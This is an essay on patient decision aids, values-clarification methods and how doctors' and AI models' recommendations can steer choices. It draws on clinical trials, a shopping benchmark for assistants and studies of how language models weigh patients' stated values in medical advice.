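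The assistant could easily slant the wording. If it described three of these letters as "a warm note asking for support", "a list of grievances" and "putting Mum in a home", few users would pick the second or third. The table gives no probabilities because the assistant has no data on how this sister reacts to letters, and it should not make any up. It should also use "might" for every option instead of saying that one "will" cause a row and another "could" help.

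Keeping the rows the same length is misleading in one case. A care home costs far more than a few weekends of help and is much harder to reverse, so its row should include both facts, even though that would make it longer than the others.

Developers could test menus like this in much the same way as decision aids. They could vary the order of the rows and see whether people who have not decided what to write choose differently. They could also send the same request a hundred times in slightly different words and look for letters the assistant rarely suggests.

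## Helping people work out what matters to them

Someone can understand a fair list of options and still not know which she wants. Many decision aids therefore help with values clarification, the process of sorting out what matters to a person for a given decision. The help is implicit if the aid only describes the options in detail or encourages her to think about what is important to her. It is explicit if she has to do something to work out what matters, such as fill in a worksheet, move sliders on a website, or talk it through with someone.

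Patients often seem to need help working out what matters to them. An earlier review, also titled *Clarifying values* (Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues, 2013), describes men with early prostate cancer who listed the features that affected their treatment decision before and after using a decision aid. Almost all changed their lists within a few hours, although they had already discussed the decision with a urologist and a radiation oncologist.

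### The main methods

Witteman and colleagues list 13 explicit methods. These are the main ones, with examples for a patient deciding how to treat a slipped disc:

| Method | What the patient does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | Lists the advantages and drawbacks of each option, or marks those that matter to her. | She marks "quick relief" in favour of surgery and "risk of nerve damage" against it. |
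| Rating | Scores the importance of each feature separately. | Quick relief gets 9 out of 10, and avoiding complications gets 8. |
| Ranking | Puts the features in order of importance. | Relief comes first, complications second and time off work third. |
| Point allocation | Divides a fixed number of points among the features. | She gives them 50, 30 and 20 points. |
| Conjoint analysis | Compares made-up treatments, and software estimates her priorities from her answers. | She chooses between quick relief with a higher risk and slow relief with a lower one. |
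| Time trade-off | Says how many years of life she would give up to avoid a state of health. | She would accept 18 healthy years instead of 20 with back pain. |
| Open discussion | Talks about what matters to her, sometimes with a list of topics. | She tells a nurse about the last time she was stuck in bed. |
| Multicriteria decision analysis | Says how much each feature matters, and a model calculates how well each option fits. | The model reports that medication fits her answers better than surgery. |

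A patient using a rating scale can avoid choosing between treatment features by giving everything a 10. If she has 100 points to divide, she can give more to pain relief only by taking some from another feature. Ranking also makes her choose, but it doesn't record whether her first priority matters slightly more than her second or ten times as much. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, add that the top and bottom of a long ranked list are reliable, but the middle is less so.

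The time trade-off measures how much a patient values a state of health. If she considers 18 healthy years as good as 20 years with back pain, she values a year with the pain at 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9 of a healthy year. This makes different illnesses comparable, but she may find it strange to trade away years of her life when neither of her treatment options would shorten it.

In conjoint analysis, the patient compares whole treatments, and software infers from her answers how much each feature matters to her, instead of asking her directly. The adaptive version uses her earlier answers to find pairs she will probably value about equally, so she has fewer comparisons to make. People tend to study the details at first and then go by their overall impression, which Yılmaz and colleagues thought might suit patients who have difficulty with numbers.

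Listing pros and cons was the most common approach in the 2013 review, making up 46% of 61 methods. But research outside medicine suggests that people who reason about pros and cons concentrate on obvious, easily described features, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. A woman writing to her sister about their mother can easily count the weekends she has spent on care, but may find it harder to say that she misses her sister. Fagerlin and colleagues caution that most of this research concerned imaginary or familiar decisions, so it may not apply to serious medical ones.

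### How a leading question can change the result

Multicriteria decision analysis goes furthest towards answering the question for the patient. Each option has a score between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the patient gives each feature a weight. The model multiplies every score by its weight and adds up the results:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃

Suppose that the two treatments for a slipped disc have these scores, which are invented for the example:

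| Option | Pain relief | Avoiding complications | Keeping up with work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: surgery | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B: medication | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A patient divides 100 points among the features and gives them 50, 30 and 20. The totals are

- A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.57
- B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.68

Medication fits her answers better. But suppose that the nurse helping her with the form had said, "It's the pain that brought you here, so how much more does getting rid of it matter than everything else?" The patient has no firm view, and the question implies that pain should count for much more than the rest. She gives it 80 points and divides the other 20 in the same proportion as before, 12 for complications and 8 for work. Now the totals are

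- A: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.71
- B: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.63

Surgery comes out ahead, though the nurse never mentioned it and may have had no opinion about it. The scores have not changed, and the patient still thinks complications matter one and a half times as much as work. She would probably accept the result as a fair summary of her values, since she supplied the weights herself.

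A doctor can rely less on exact weights by working out where the answer changes. Surgery is 0.2 better than medication for pain. Medication is 0.5 better for complications and 0.3 better for work, an average advantage of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 if she keeps the weights for those two in the same proportion. If *w* is the weight for pain, the options tie when 0.2*w* = 0.42(1 − *w*), or when *w* is about 0.68. He could then tell her that surgery comes out ahead only if pain relief matters to her about twice as much as complications and work combined. If she is sure that it doesn't, she doesn't need to choose between 45 and 55 points. If she can't say, the result depends on a number that she more or less made up, and he shouldn't present the result as her preference.

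A weighted sum also assumes that enough of one good thing can make up for a lack of another. A patient might instead rule out any treatment with more than a certain risk of nerve damage, however well it relieves pain. Patients may also be unable to add a feature that the designers left out, as Witteman and colleagues point out. A patient who cares for her mother at home may worry mainly about how soon she could lift her mother again, and the table above has no column for that.

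### How far the method itself affects the answer

Trials suggest that people's stated priorities depend on how researchers ask about them. Pignone, Brenner and colleagues gave adults aged 48 to 75 basic information about bowel cancer screening. One group then made 16 choices between made-up screening tests, while the other rated and ranked the features of the tests. According to *Conjoint Analysis vs. Rating and Ranking for Values Clarification*, a conference abstract on the trial, the ability to prevent bowel cancer and deaths from it was the most important feature for 56% of the first group and 76% of the second. The trial had only 104 participants, so the true difference could be from 3 to 37 percentage points.

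*Comparing three techniques for eliciting patient values for decision making* (Pignone, Howard and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in a larger trial of 911 men who considered PSA screening, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. About 54% of those who rated and ranked the features of screening said that the chance of dying from the disease mattered most, compared with 35% of those who only read a table of benefits and harms and 33% of those who made a series of choices between alternatives.

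These trials compared different people, but the same person's answer can also depend on how they are asked. *Using a discrete choice experiment to inform the design of programs*, a study of bowel cancer screening in North Carolina, asked people which feature of a screening program mattered most to them and also inferred it from their choices. The two methods agreed for only 66 of 148 people.

In both trials, though, the groups were about equally likely to say they intended to be screened. People's priorities seem to shift more easily than their decisions, perhaps because people rarely calculate a decision from a list of priorities. A multicriteria model does, so a shift in priorities that might not have changed their own decision can change the model's result.

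Wording may affect decisions too. Howard, Brenner and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of US and Australian men's values and preferences*, analysed the same 911 men. When the men had to choose between two unnamed options described only by their effects, about a third picked the one that resembled PSA screening. When the researchers named the test, 76% said they intended to have it. The second question also differed in form, asking how far the men agreed with a statement. Many men already knew the test, and 42% had taken it in the past year. Howard and colleagues suggest that the men either didn't know what the test does or saw benefits in it that the description left out.

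Patients with serious illnesses may be harder to influence. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomised trial, researchers required some hospital patients to answer intuitively and encouraged others to deliberate. The two groups expressed similar preferences about life support in four scenarios. These patients may already have had views about life support, in which case careful thought would have had less to change. The result is evidence that not every exercise creates the preference it records.

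### Whether the methods help

The best summary of the evidence is the 2021 review by Witteman and colleagues, which covers 33 articles with randomised trials of 43 explicit methods, or exercises that help people work out what matters to them. In the 11 trials with usable figures, people who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely than those who didn't to make a choice that conflicted with what they had said mattered to them.

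In 14 trials, the exercises also reduced decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations. Decisional conflict is a questionnaire measure of how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision. In the study by Yılmaz and colleagues, a reduction of that size would be about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Witteman and colleagues conclude that decision aids should include an explicit method for helping people work out what matters to them. The benefits are small, but adding a short exercise takes little effort.

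Multicriteria decision analysis did best at producing choices that matched people's values. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because the method resembles the way they measured the match. People use the model to see which option fits the values they stated, and the researchers then count whether they chose it. A patient who gave pain 80 points and then chose surgery could count as a success, even if a nurse's question had prompted that score.

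In a series of experiments included in the review, all the participants imagined the same choice between two operations for colon cancer, which allows a closer comparison of the methods. Dividing up points reduced decisional conflict and led to more choices that matched people's values. Rating scales and lists of pros and cons reduced conflict but did not improve the match. Only the people dividing points had to make trade-offs, which may explain the difference. However, across all the trials in the review, methods that required trade-offs did no better than the others.

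Imaginary choices like these strongly influenced the review's main results. Witteman and colleagues found no difference between real and imaginary decisions, but they want more trials with patients facing real ones. Some trials also did not test what people knew, so a choice could match values that rested on a misunderstanding.

Open discussion did not perform strongly overall, but results varied widely between trials. In a trial of 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, it improved communication about future care but increased distress. In another trial, of 894 women with heavy periods, those who discussed what mattered to them had fewer invasive treatments and were more satisfied, and their care cost less. Information alone did not change which treatments the women had. Most people use AI assistants through conversation, so open discussion is the method that comes most naturally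 to an assistant, but the evidence for it is mixed.

### Feeling clear and choosing consistently

A patient who chooses in line with her values may not feel any clearer about them. Yılmaz and colleagues asked 282 people who had had a different cancer to imagine having early lung cancer that doctors could treat with surgery or precisely targeted radiotherapy. One group only read about the treatments, another also ranked six features, and a third compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments in an adaptive conjoint analysis.

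The conjoint group's treatment preferences matched their values more often. Compared with that group, people who did no exercise had 0.42 times the odds of a match, and those who ranked the features had 0.52 times the odds. But the conjoint group did not feel significantly clearer about what mattered to them. They averaged 81 out of 100 for clarity, compared with 82 for people who did no exercise and 85 for those who ranked the features. Their decisional conflict was no lower either.

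One explanation is that people already felt clear about what mattered to them, so there was little room to improve. Yılmaz and colleagues think some of them may have felt clear only because they had read about the treatments. If so, a user who reads a list of options and then tells an assistant she knows what she wants may be mistaken.

The better match may also come partly from how the researchers measured it. They had not planned to measure it, and devised a rough method after collecting the data. They inferred the conjoint group's values from choices between treatments, but used a ranked list for everyone else. Inferring values from choices may be a better way to predict which treatment people will choose, whether or not making those choices helped anyone to think.

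Compared with doing no exercise, conjoint analysis made people who considered themselves poor with numbers feel clearer, but made people who were confident with numbers feel less clear. Ranking seemed to help older people feel clearer but not younger ones.

After the conjoint analysis, people learned which features had mattered most in their answers, but not which treatment best matched those answers. Yılmaz and colleagues feared that naming the treatment might steer the decision too much, although they note that earlier research found this feedback to be an important part of the more effective methods. The slipped-disc example suggests a compromise, which is to tell people the result and how much their weights would have to change to produce a different one.

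### Questions, examples and explanations

The clinical methods all assume that a person can respond once somebody asks her in the right way. But if a shopper has never heard of lyocell, a kind of fabric, no question, ranking or set of points will show whether she prefers it to viscose. Saracay and colleagues built a model of such users in June 2026, called COPREF, which is short for "co-constructed preferences". It borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features:

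- A shopper can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price or size, as soon as someone asks.
- She can judge an *experience* feature only when she sees some examples. She may not know which neckline she wants until she looks at a few sweaters.
- She needs an explanation before she can have a preference about a *credence* feature, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell.

In the model, the user starts out aware of only a few of her preferences. The assistant can make her aware of another by using a method that suits the feature it concerns. A question is enough for a search feature, though an example or an explanation also works. An experience feature needs an example, and a credence feature needs an explanation.

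The letter to a sister could involve all three. If the assistant asks, the user can say when she needs help. She may not know how blunt she wants to be until she sees two possible opening lines. She can't decide whether to suggest respite care until someone explains that it means a short stay for their mother so that the family can rest.

In Saracay and colleagues' study of 25 sweater shoppers, people stated a preference 75% of the time after asking for an explanation and 85% of the time after asking for examples. 44% of participants asked for both kinds of help. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated in the same way, so an assistant has to notice what each user finds difficult rather than decide in advance that necklines need pictures and fabrics need explaining.

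The study is small, and most of the participants were probably under 30. The researchers also defined success generously, counting a preference as "unlocked" if the person typed any answer at all. Someone who wrote "round neck" after seeing four pictures may have discovered a lasting taste or just picked the nicest picture, and nobody asked her again later.

### The COSHOP benchmark

To test whether assistants give users this kind of help, Saracay and colleagues built a shopping test called COSHOP. It has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real customer, and her target is an item the customer bought or rated highly. An assistant talks to her for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of more than 26,000 items, and recommends five. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences she has become aware of. The assistant succeeds if she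 picks the target.

The highest success rate any of the five models tested reached with any kind of product was 56%, by GPT-5.2 with clothes. The best results were 46% for films and 20% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation, so searching was not the main problem.

That fall combines two difficulties, since the assistant has to ask about many features and find the right way to help with each. Results for GPT-5.2 separate them. It averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed an example or explanation, so the second difficulty roughly halved its success.

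The models asked many questions and showed examples, but in a typical conversation they explained nothing, even though their instructions summarised the theory behind the test. Many of their examples were wasted because they described items by repeating features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full ones from the catalogue, its average success rose from 36% to 46%. GPT-5.2 failed differently, ending 37% of its conversations after two turns and using a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly.

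Real shoppers might be easier to help than the simulated ones. The researchers sorted the features using each customer's purchase history, and some results were odd. All 100 simulated clothes shoppers needed to see examples before they could say whether they wanted something waterproof, and all 100 readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about the author. Most people can answer both questions right away. Another language model identified which features each question referred to, and it was right only 74% of the time. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence about ordinary shopping, and newer models may do better. The lack of explanations is more informative because it reflects what the models did, not how the simulated shoppers reacted.

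### When there is no target to find

COPREF models how people discover their preferences more than how they construct them, because its user has a fixed target from the start and never changes her mind. If *x*\* is the target sweater, her preferred neckline is whatever neckline *x*\* has. The conversation affects whether she becomes aware of this preference, but not what it is. If *x*\* has a round neck, an assistant could show her only V-necks and she would still learn that she wanted a round neck.

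The assumption is practical because researchers can score an assistant only if they know the right answer. It may also be accurate for some shoppers, such as someone who has forgotten the name of a film she wants to see again. But when a user's intention is half-formed, her preference about a feature may depend on the conversation that led up to it. Someone who needs help with a letter might want a warm letter after reading a warm opening line and then a cold one. If she had read a furious opening first, the cold opening might have seemed about right, and either preference would have been genuine when she expressed it.

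COSHOP rewards an assistant for uncovering as many preferences as possible. This makes sense if each preference brings the shopper closer to her target. But when a user has no target, a long series of questions can lead her to form opinions she wouldn't otherwise have had about the letter's tone, its length, the order of the complaints and whether to mention money. She may then feel bound by those opinions because she has stated them. The assistant could instead ask about the one or two things that would change the letter most, and leave the rest open until she has a draft to react to.

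Examples probably need the most care. They help most when a user can't yet describe her preference, but they also supply the content of her answer. A single finished draft gives her nothing to compare it with. Two or three short openings that differ in an obvious way would let her notice what she is reacting to, and the assistant could ask what she liked or disliked about each before suggesting a reason. She should also be able to reject them all. If the assistant shows only a warm request and a polite one, she can choose between them without considering whether she wants to ask for anything.

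An explanation leaves more of the decision to the user, because she can check a fact about respite care and then ignore it. But the assistant can still influence her by explaining only one of the possibilities.

Someone without a target may need to return to an earlier answer, which COPREF's user never does. She might say at the start that she wants to be fair to her sister, then realise while reading the openings that she is too tired to care about fairness this month. The assistant could usefully ask, "You said at first that you wanted to be fair to her. Is that still the main thing?", even though in COSHOP a question about something the user has already said is a wasted turn.

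To find out how often this matters, researchers could repeat the sweater study with people randomly assigned to see one of two different but equally fair sets of examples, then ask everyone again a week later. If both groups ended up with similar preferences that lasted, the examples would mostly have helped people discover what they liked. If the groups differed, the examples would have created at least part of the preference, and an 85% success rate would also measure the assistant's influence.

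## Advice, recommendation and steering

Patients facing difficult decisions often ask their doctor for a recommendation (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011, *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*). They may ask even after hearing the options and thinking about what matters to them. A recommendation may be the help a patient needs, or it may replace an opinion she was only starting to form. Clinicians have long disagreed about whether to give one.

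### Whether a clinician should recommend

Genetic counsellors have traditionally been non-directive, meaning they don't recommend a choice. Suppose a couple learn that they both carry a gene variant that causes cystic fibrosis, so any child they conceive has a 1 in 4 chance of the disease. They could conceive without tests, test during pregnancy, use IVF and test the embryos, use donated eggs or sperm, adopt, or have no children. A non-directive counsellor explains the risk and the options and asks the couple how they feel about each option.

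Genetic counselling developed after the Second World War, when people remembered eugenics programmes that had sterilised men and women to stop them from passing on supposed defects. Counsellors did not want to give opinions on who should be born. They also drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who believed that clients could work out their own solutions if the therapist listened without directing them.

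This argument is persuasive for a couple deciding whether to have a child, because a counsellor has no special knowledge of what would make their lives good. It is weaker for a knee operation, because a surgeon who has watched hundreds of patients recover knows things that a table of figures leaves out. A patient who asks for the surgeon's opinion may be asking for that knowledge.

Critics of non-directiveness think that a doctor who withholds his opinion abandons the patient just when she asks for help. She may conclude that he doesn't care which treatment she has, or that the treatments hardly differ. *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making* (Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that people can feel less certain and less satisfied without a recommendation. Yet in interviews for *The views of women and their physicians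 on decision-making*, a paper on treatment for urinary incontinence, some physicians said they felt uncomfortable recommending a treatment even when a patient asked them to.

A doctor who avoids giving advice can still influence the patient. In the same interviews, the more physicians preferred a treatment, the more they tried to steer women towards it. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* describes doctors who list several options but also hint at the one they prefer, rule some out, or argue for one. Steering means moving a person towards an option through something other than reasons she can see and weigh. A doctor who sounds bored whenever he mentions physiotherapy is steering. If he says "I'd suggest surgery, because you told me you want to play football again", he is giving advice, and the patient can reply that football matters less to her than he thinks.

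Under a middle rule, the doctor gives advice after the patient has said what matters to her, and gives reasons that refer to what she said. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017), in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, hold that recommendations are compatible with shared decision-making when doctors follow this rule. The deliberative model goes further and allows the doctor to argue that the patient should care about something else.

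MDedge, a medical news site, reports practical advice from Ubel, who also worked on the prostate cancer study. A doctor can ask the patient to think aloud about what she has read, repeat in her own words what he told her, and say what sounds good and bad to her about each treatment. He can also tell her that he is the expert on the medical facts and she is the expert on herself.

The wording of the advice matters too. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, lists five forms of treatment recommendation: pronouncements, proposals, suggestions, offers and assertions. A pronouncement such as "I'm starting you on tablets" leaves the patient less room to disagree than an offer such as "Would you like to try some tablets?"

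Patients sometimes ask what the doctor would do in their place, which may get a different answer from asking what he recommends. Ubel and colleagues gave 698 American primary care physicians a hypothetical case of bird flu with two options, one of which had a higher death rate but fewer unpleasant effects for survivors. Among physicians choosing for themselves, 62.9% took the option with the higher death rate, but only 48.5% of those advising a patient recommended it. Neither answer is dishonest, but a patient who hears only one may not realise that the doctor would have answered the other question differently.

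### How far a recommendation moves people

Experiments suggest that advice has a large effect, even when people have little reason to follow it. Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers imaginary cases in which one treatment was obviously better for their health. The doctor recommended that treatment in some versions, advised against it in others, and gave no recommendation in the rest. The doctor's advice significantly affected what people chose. Some may have reasoned that a doctor who advised against the better treatment must know something the description left out.

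Meinhardt and colleagues asked 201 people, mostly university students, to imagine a torn knee ligament that surgery and physiotherapy would treat equally well. Participants read about both treatments and rated their preference from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy). They then watched a video in which a doctor explained the treatments again and recommended one, chosen at random. The doctor also said that the choice should depend only on the participant's preference.

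Afterwards, people whose doctor had recommended surgery averaged 3.51 and those whose doctor had recommended physiotherapy averaged 5.64, a gap of 2.13 points, or over a third of the scale. The groups had not differed beforehand. About 30% said the recommendation was the most important reason for their choice. People also came to think better of the treatment their doctor had recommended, so they were not simply obeying.

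The true effect may be a little smaller, because the researchers excluded people who could not remember which treatment the doctor had recommended. The participants also had healthy knees and could not talk to the doctor. Still, the doctor's recommendation swayed their choices even though he told them outright to follow their own preferences. When an assistant adds "but it's entirely up to you", it probably does little to reduce the influence of its advice.

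Waiting until the patient has formed a view does not remove the effect either. Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians’ recommendations are given early or late*, asked patients with schizophrenia to imagine choosing between two drugs that worked about equally well but had different side effects, such as a dry mouth or tiredness. According to Fierce Healthcare's news report, *Study*, 208 patients took part, and 49 of those who received late advice went against their earlier choice. A late recommendation can undo a whole shared decision in seconds, according to the same report.

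This is a problem for the middle rule if it only requires the doctor to ask before recommending. A doctor could listen to a woman who would rather have a dry mouth than feel tired, then recommend the drug that makes her tired without saying why. He would have followed the rule even though his advice ignored her answer. If he has to explain how the recommendation follows from what she told him, either of them could notice the mistake.

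People do not always follow advice. *Patient-Reported Factors Associated With Older Adults’ Cancer Screening Decision-making* reviews studies in which older people usually did what their doctors recommended about screening, but in one study 43% still wanted to be screened after a doctor had advised them to stop. Some were sceptical of the advice, especially when the doctor justified it by their life expectancy. They had presumably been having the tests for years, and a settled habit is harder to change than a new preference about a hypothetical knee problem.

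### Prostate cancer and the urologist's advice

Scherr and colleagues followed the real treatment decisions of 257 men with early prostate cancer at four American hospitals for military veterans. Surgery and radiation can damage sexual and urinary function, while active surveillance means living with untreated cancer and having regular tests. All the men received a decision aid, and before seeing a urologist they said which treatments they thought they might have if they turned out to have cancer. The researchers also measured the men's interest in sex and anxiety about cancer, recorded the appointments, and later checked which treatment each man had received.

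The researchers had full data on treatment for 211 men:

| Urologist's recommendation | Number of men | Had surgery or radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery or radiation | 118 | 97 (82%) |
| Neutral | 56 | 14 (25%) |
| Active surveillance | 37 | 2 (5%) |

The urologists' recommendations predicted which treatment the men had, but the men's own earlier preferences did not. The recommendations depended mainly on the man's age and his Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive the cancer looks under a microscope. Of 41 men who had leaned towards surveillance, only two had a urologist who recommended it.

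The study was observational, so it does not by itself prove that the advice caused the choices. A man with a more aggressive tumour might have chosen surgery whatever the urologist said. The link between advice and choice remained after the researchers allowed for age and Gleason score, but a urologist could have seen other signs in the scans or notes. The men also stated their preferences before they knew their diagnosis, and a man may reasonably change his mind once he learns he has cancer.

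In the recorded appointments, urologists asked about sexual function or activity 67% of the time, but asked how important sex was to the man in only 12% of appointments and discussed how it might affect his choice of treatment in 13%. Advice can't reflect a preference that the doctor hasn't asked about. Some men did resist the advice they were given, including one who chose surveillance because he couldn't afford to miss work. Most of the urologists were still in training, so more experienced ones might have asked more often.

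When the evidence is as unsettled as it was here, a man's feelings about impotence or about living with a cancer should count for a good deal. The urologists could defend their recommendations by citing a 2012 national guideline, which did not list surveillance as an option for men with a Gleason score of 7 and more than ten years to live. One large trial also found that surgery reduced deaths by 11 percentage points compared with watchful waiting, but that result came out after these appointments, and another trial, in men more like these, found no survival benefit.

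Patients may not notice that their preferences played no part. Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* describes a later study in which, again, only the physician's recommendation predicted whether men chose active treatment. Yet the men were highly satisfied and felt little conflict about their decisions. Their doctors might have quietly taken their preferences into account, but it is equally possible that people feel comfortable once an expert has told them what to do.

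The recommendation also depends on which specialist a man sees. Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues (2022) found that urologists and radiation oncologists who saw the same patients disagreed more often than they agreed. When they disagreed, urologists more often recommended surgery, while radiation oncologists tended to call radiation and surgery equally appropriate. About 35% of the men received a treatment that only one of their two doctors had recommended.

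Surgeons can admit that they lean towards surgery so that patients discount their advice, but a patient may take the admission as proof of honesty and rely on the advice more. University of Utah Health (2016) reports research in which patients were more likely to trust doctors who admitted a bias. Fagerlin, one of the researchers, thinks the surgeons were sincere but says that such disclosures should be "well thought out". A second opinion from another specialty protects the patient better, because it gives her an argument for a different treatment.

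### Whether a decision aid may nudge

Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013) argue in *Decision aids* that balance should not always be the goal of a decision aid, and they identify three situations in which an aid may favour an option. One of their examples is early prostate cancer, where they suggest that an aid might promote surveillance because doctors often fail to tell men that it is a reasonable alternative to immediate surgery or radiation. They acknowledge that their argument is controversial.

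*Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* (2018) defines nudges as communication techniques that influence patients' choices in a predictable direction. For example, a decision aid could list surveillance first or describe it as what most men in this position choose. The argument for doing so is that it could counter a patient's false belief. A man whose urologist has mentioned only surgery and radiation may still think they are his only real options after reading a table that presents every option evenly.

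Scherr's study offers some support for this, since the men all received a decision aid and then mostly had the treatment their urologist recommended. A leaflet that only describes surveillance may not sway a man whose doctor advises against it. But the same result can count against nudging, because if the urologist's recommendation outweighs the leaflet, a slight slant in the leaflet may do little. It would then be better to get urologists to ask men about their preferences.

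One objection is that a nudge gives the reader no reasons to question. He can ask his urologist why she recommends surgery, but he can't ask a leaflet why it lists surveillance first, and he may never notice that it does. If the people who wrote the leaflet think surveillance is underused, they could say so openly and give their evidence. "Doctors often don't mention this option, although it is reasonable for many men with your kind of cancer" draws attention to surveillance as well as any nudge, and the reader can judge the claim.

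Another objection is that some patients have not decided how much risk or discomfort they would accept. Defenders of a nudge can say that it corrects a mistake only if the patient has something to be mistaken about. A man who understands what surveillance involves, and has no view about living with an untreated cancer, isn't making a mistake. A nudge would make the decision for him when he could have made it himself.

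Designers can also be wrong about the facts. The two trials of surgery gave different results, so anyone who based a leaflet on just one would have steered men using disputed evidence. The prostate example is therefore a good argument for telling men plainly about an option their doctors neglect, but a weaker one for techniques that work only if the reader doesn't notice them.

### Acknowledging a patient's values without using them

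Under the middle rule, advice should change when the patient's values change. Basu (2026) tested this on four language models in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using two cases drawn from American care workers' notes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a drug or alcohol problem.

Each case came in 13 versions. One stated no preferences, and each of the others added a sentence from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". These sentences covered six subjects, including risk, cost and length of life, with one sentence for each side. With two cases and four models, this made 104 trials. The models had instructions to integrate any stated values into their reasoning, recommend a treatment, and score how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

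Basu measured the effect of a patient's statement as

shift = |score with the statement − score without it| ÷ 4

because 4 points is the largest possible move on the scale. He also set out in advance which way eight of the statements should push the score, such as down for a patient who wanted the safest option.

| Model | Average score with no stated preference | Average shift | Moved in the expected direction |
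|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values whenever she stated any, but their recommendations moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. When she stated no preference, the models differed from each other by as much or more, with GPT-5.2 rating its advice 1.5 points more aggressive than Claude and Gemini rated theirs. A patient who says little about her preferences may therefore get advice that depends mostly on which model her doctor uses.

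The small average shifts understate how much the models responded to the statements. The average includes four statements, out of twelve, about matters such as wanting a simple treatment plan, which Basu did not expect to make the advice more or less aggressive. The formula also divides by 4 even when a model could not move 4 points. DeepSeek started from 3, so it could move at most 2 points in either direction, which is a shift of 0.5. Its average shift was 0.27, more than half of that maximum.

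No one knows how large the shift should have been, either. Chest discomfort may need urgent tests even if the patient prefers natural remedies. The study had only two cases, ran each version once, and relied on the models' scores of their own advice. No doctor checked whether advice scored 4 was more aggressive than advice scored 3. The results are a good reason to test models this way, but they can't support a ranking.

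Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on one of the cases. When the model had to list the patient's values before recommending anything, its average shift fell slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146. When it had to score each treatment against several criteria, the shift rose to 0.229, and one more of the eight statements moved the advice in the expected direction. None of the differences was statistically significant, but they fit the suspicion that repeating a patient's values is easier than working out what follows from them. To check whether a model has taken a value into account, a doctor or user could change the value, ask again, and see whether the advice changes.

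### The priorities in a model's medical advice

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, looked for the values behind models' advice across a wider range of cases. They wrote 50 medical dilemmas with a language model's help, and physicians rejected more than half of the drafts and edited many of the rest. Each dilemma has two reasonable options that favour different values. In one dilemma, a doctor must either detain a psychiatric patient against his will or let him go. Labels show how each option affects four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (helping the patient), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Physicians reviewed the labels and revised them in 36% of the dilemmas.

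Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once. Chandak and colleagues then inferred how much weight each of them gave to the four values. An option scores 1 on a value if it promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. If *d* is the difference between the two options' scores on a value, *w* is the weight of that value, and *p* is the probability of choosing the first option, then

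log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

Suppose letting the patient go promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, detaining him does the reverse, and the other two values are neutral. The differences are then 2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. A doctor with a weight of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for nonmaleficence gets 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, which makes *p* about 0.65, so she would let him go about two times in three. The researchers estimate the weights from the choices and convert them into shares that add up to 100%.

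The models nearly always gave the same answer when asked about a dilemma again. Eleven of the 12 did so all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. The physicians disagreed much more, with a typical split of about 18 to 7. The models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most. In their explanations, the models usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option. When the researchers stopped requiring a choice, the models still made one in about 99% of responses.

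Each of these physicians answered only once, and a doctor might also give the same answer ten times, so the comparison does not show that a model is more rigid than a person. The worry is that if millions of people use the same model, they all get the same opinion, and will probably get it again if they ask a second time. Patients spread across 25 doctors get a range of opinions, and one who dislikes her doctor's advice can find another doctor.

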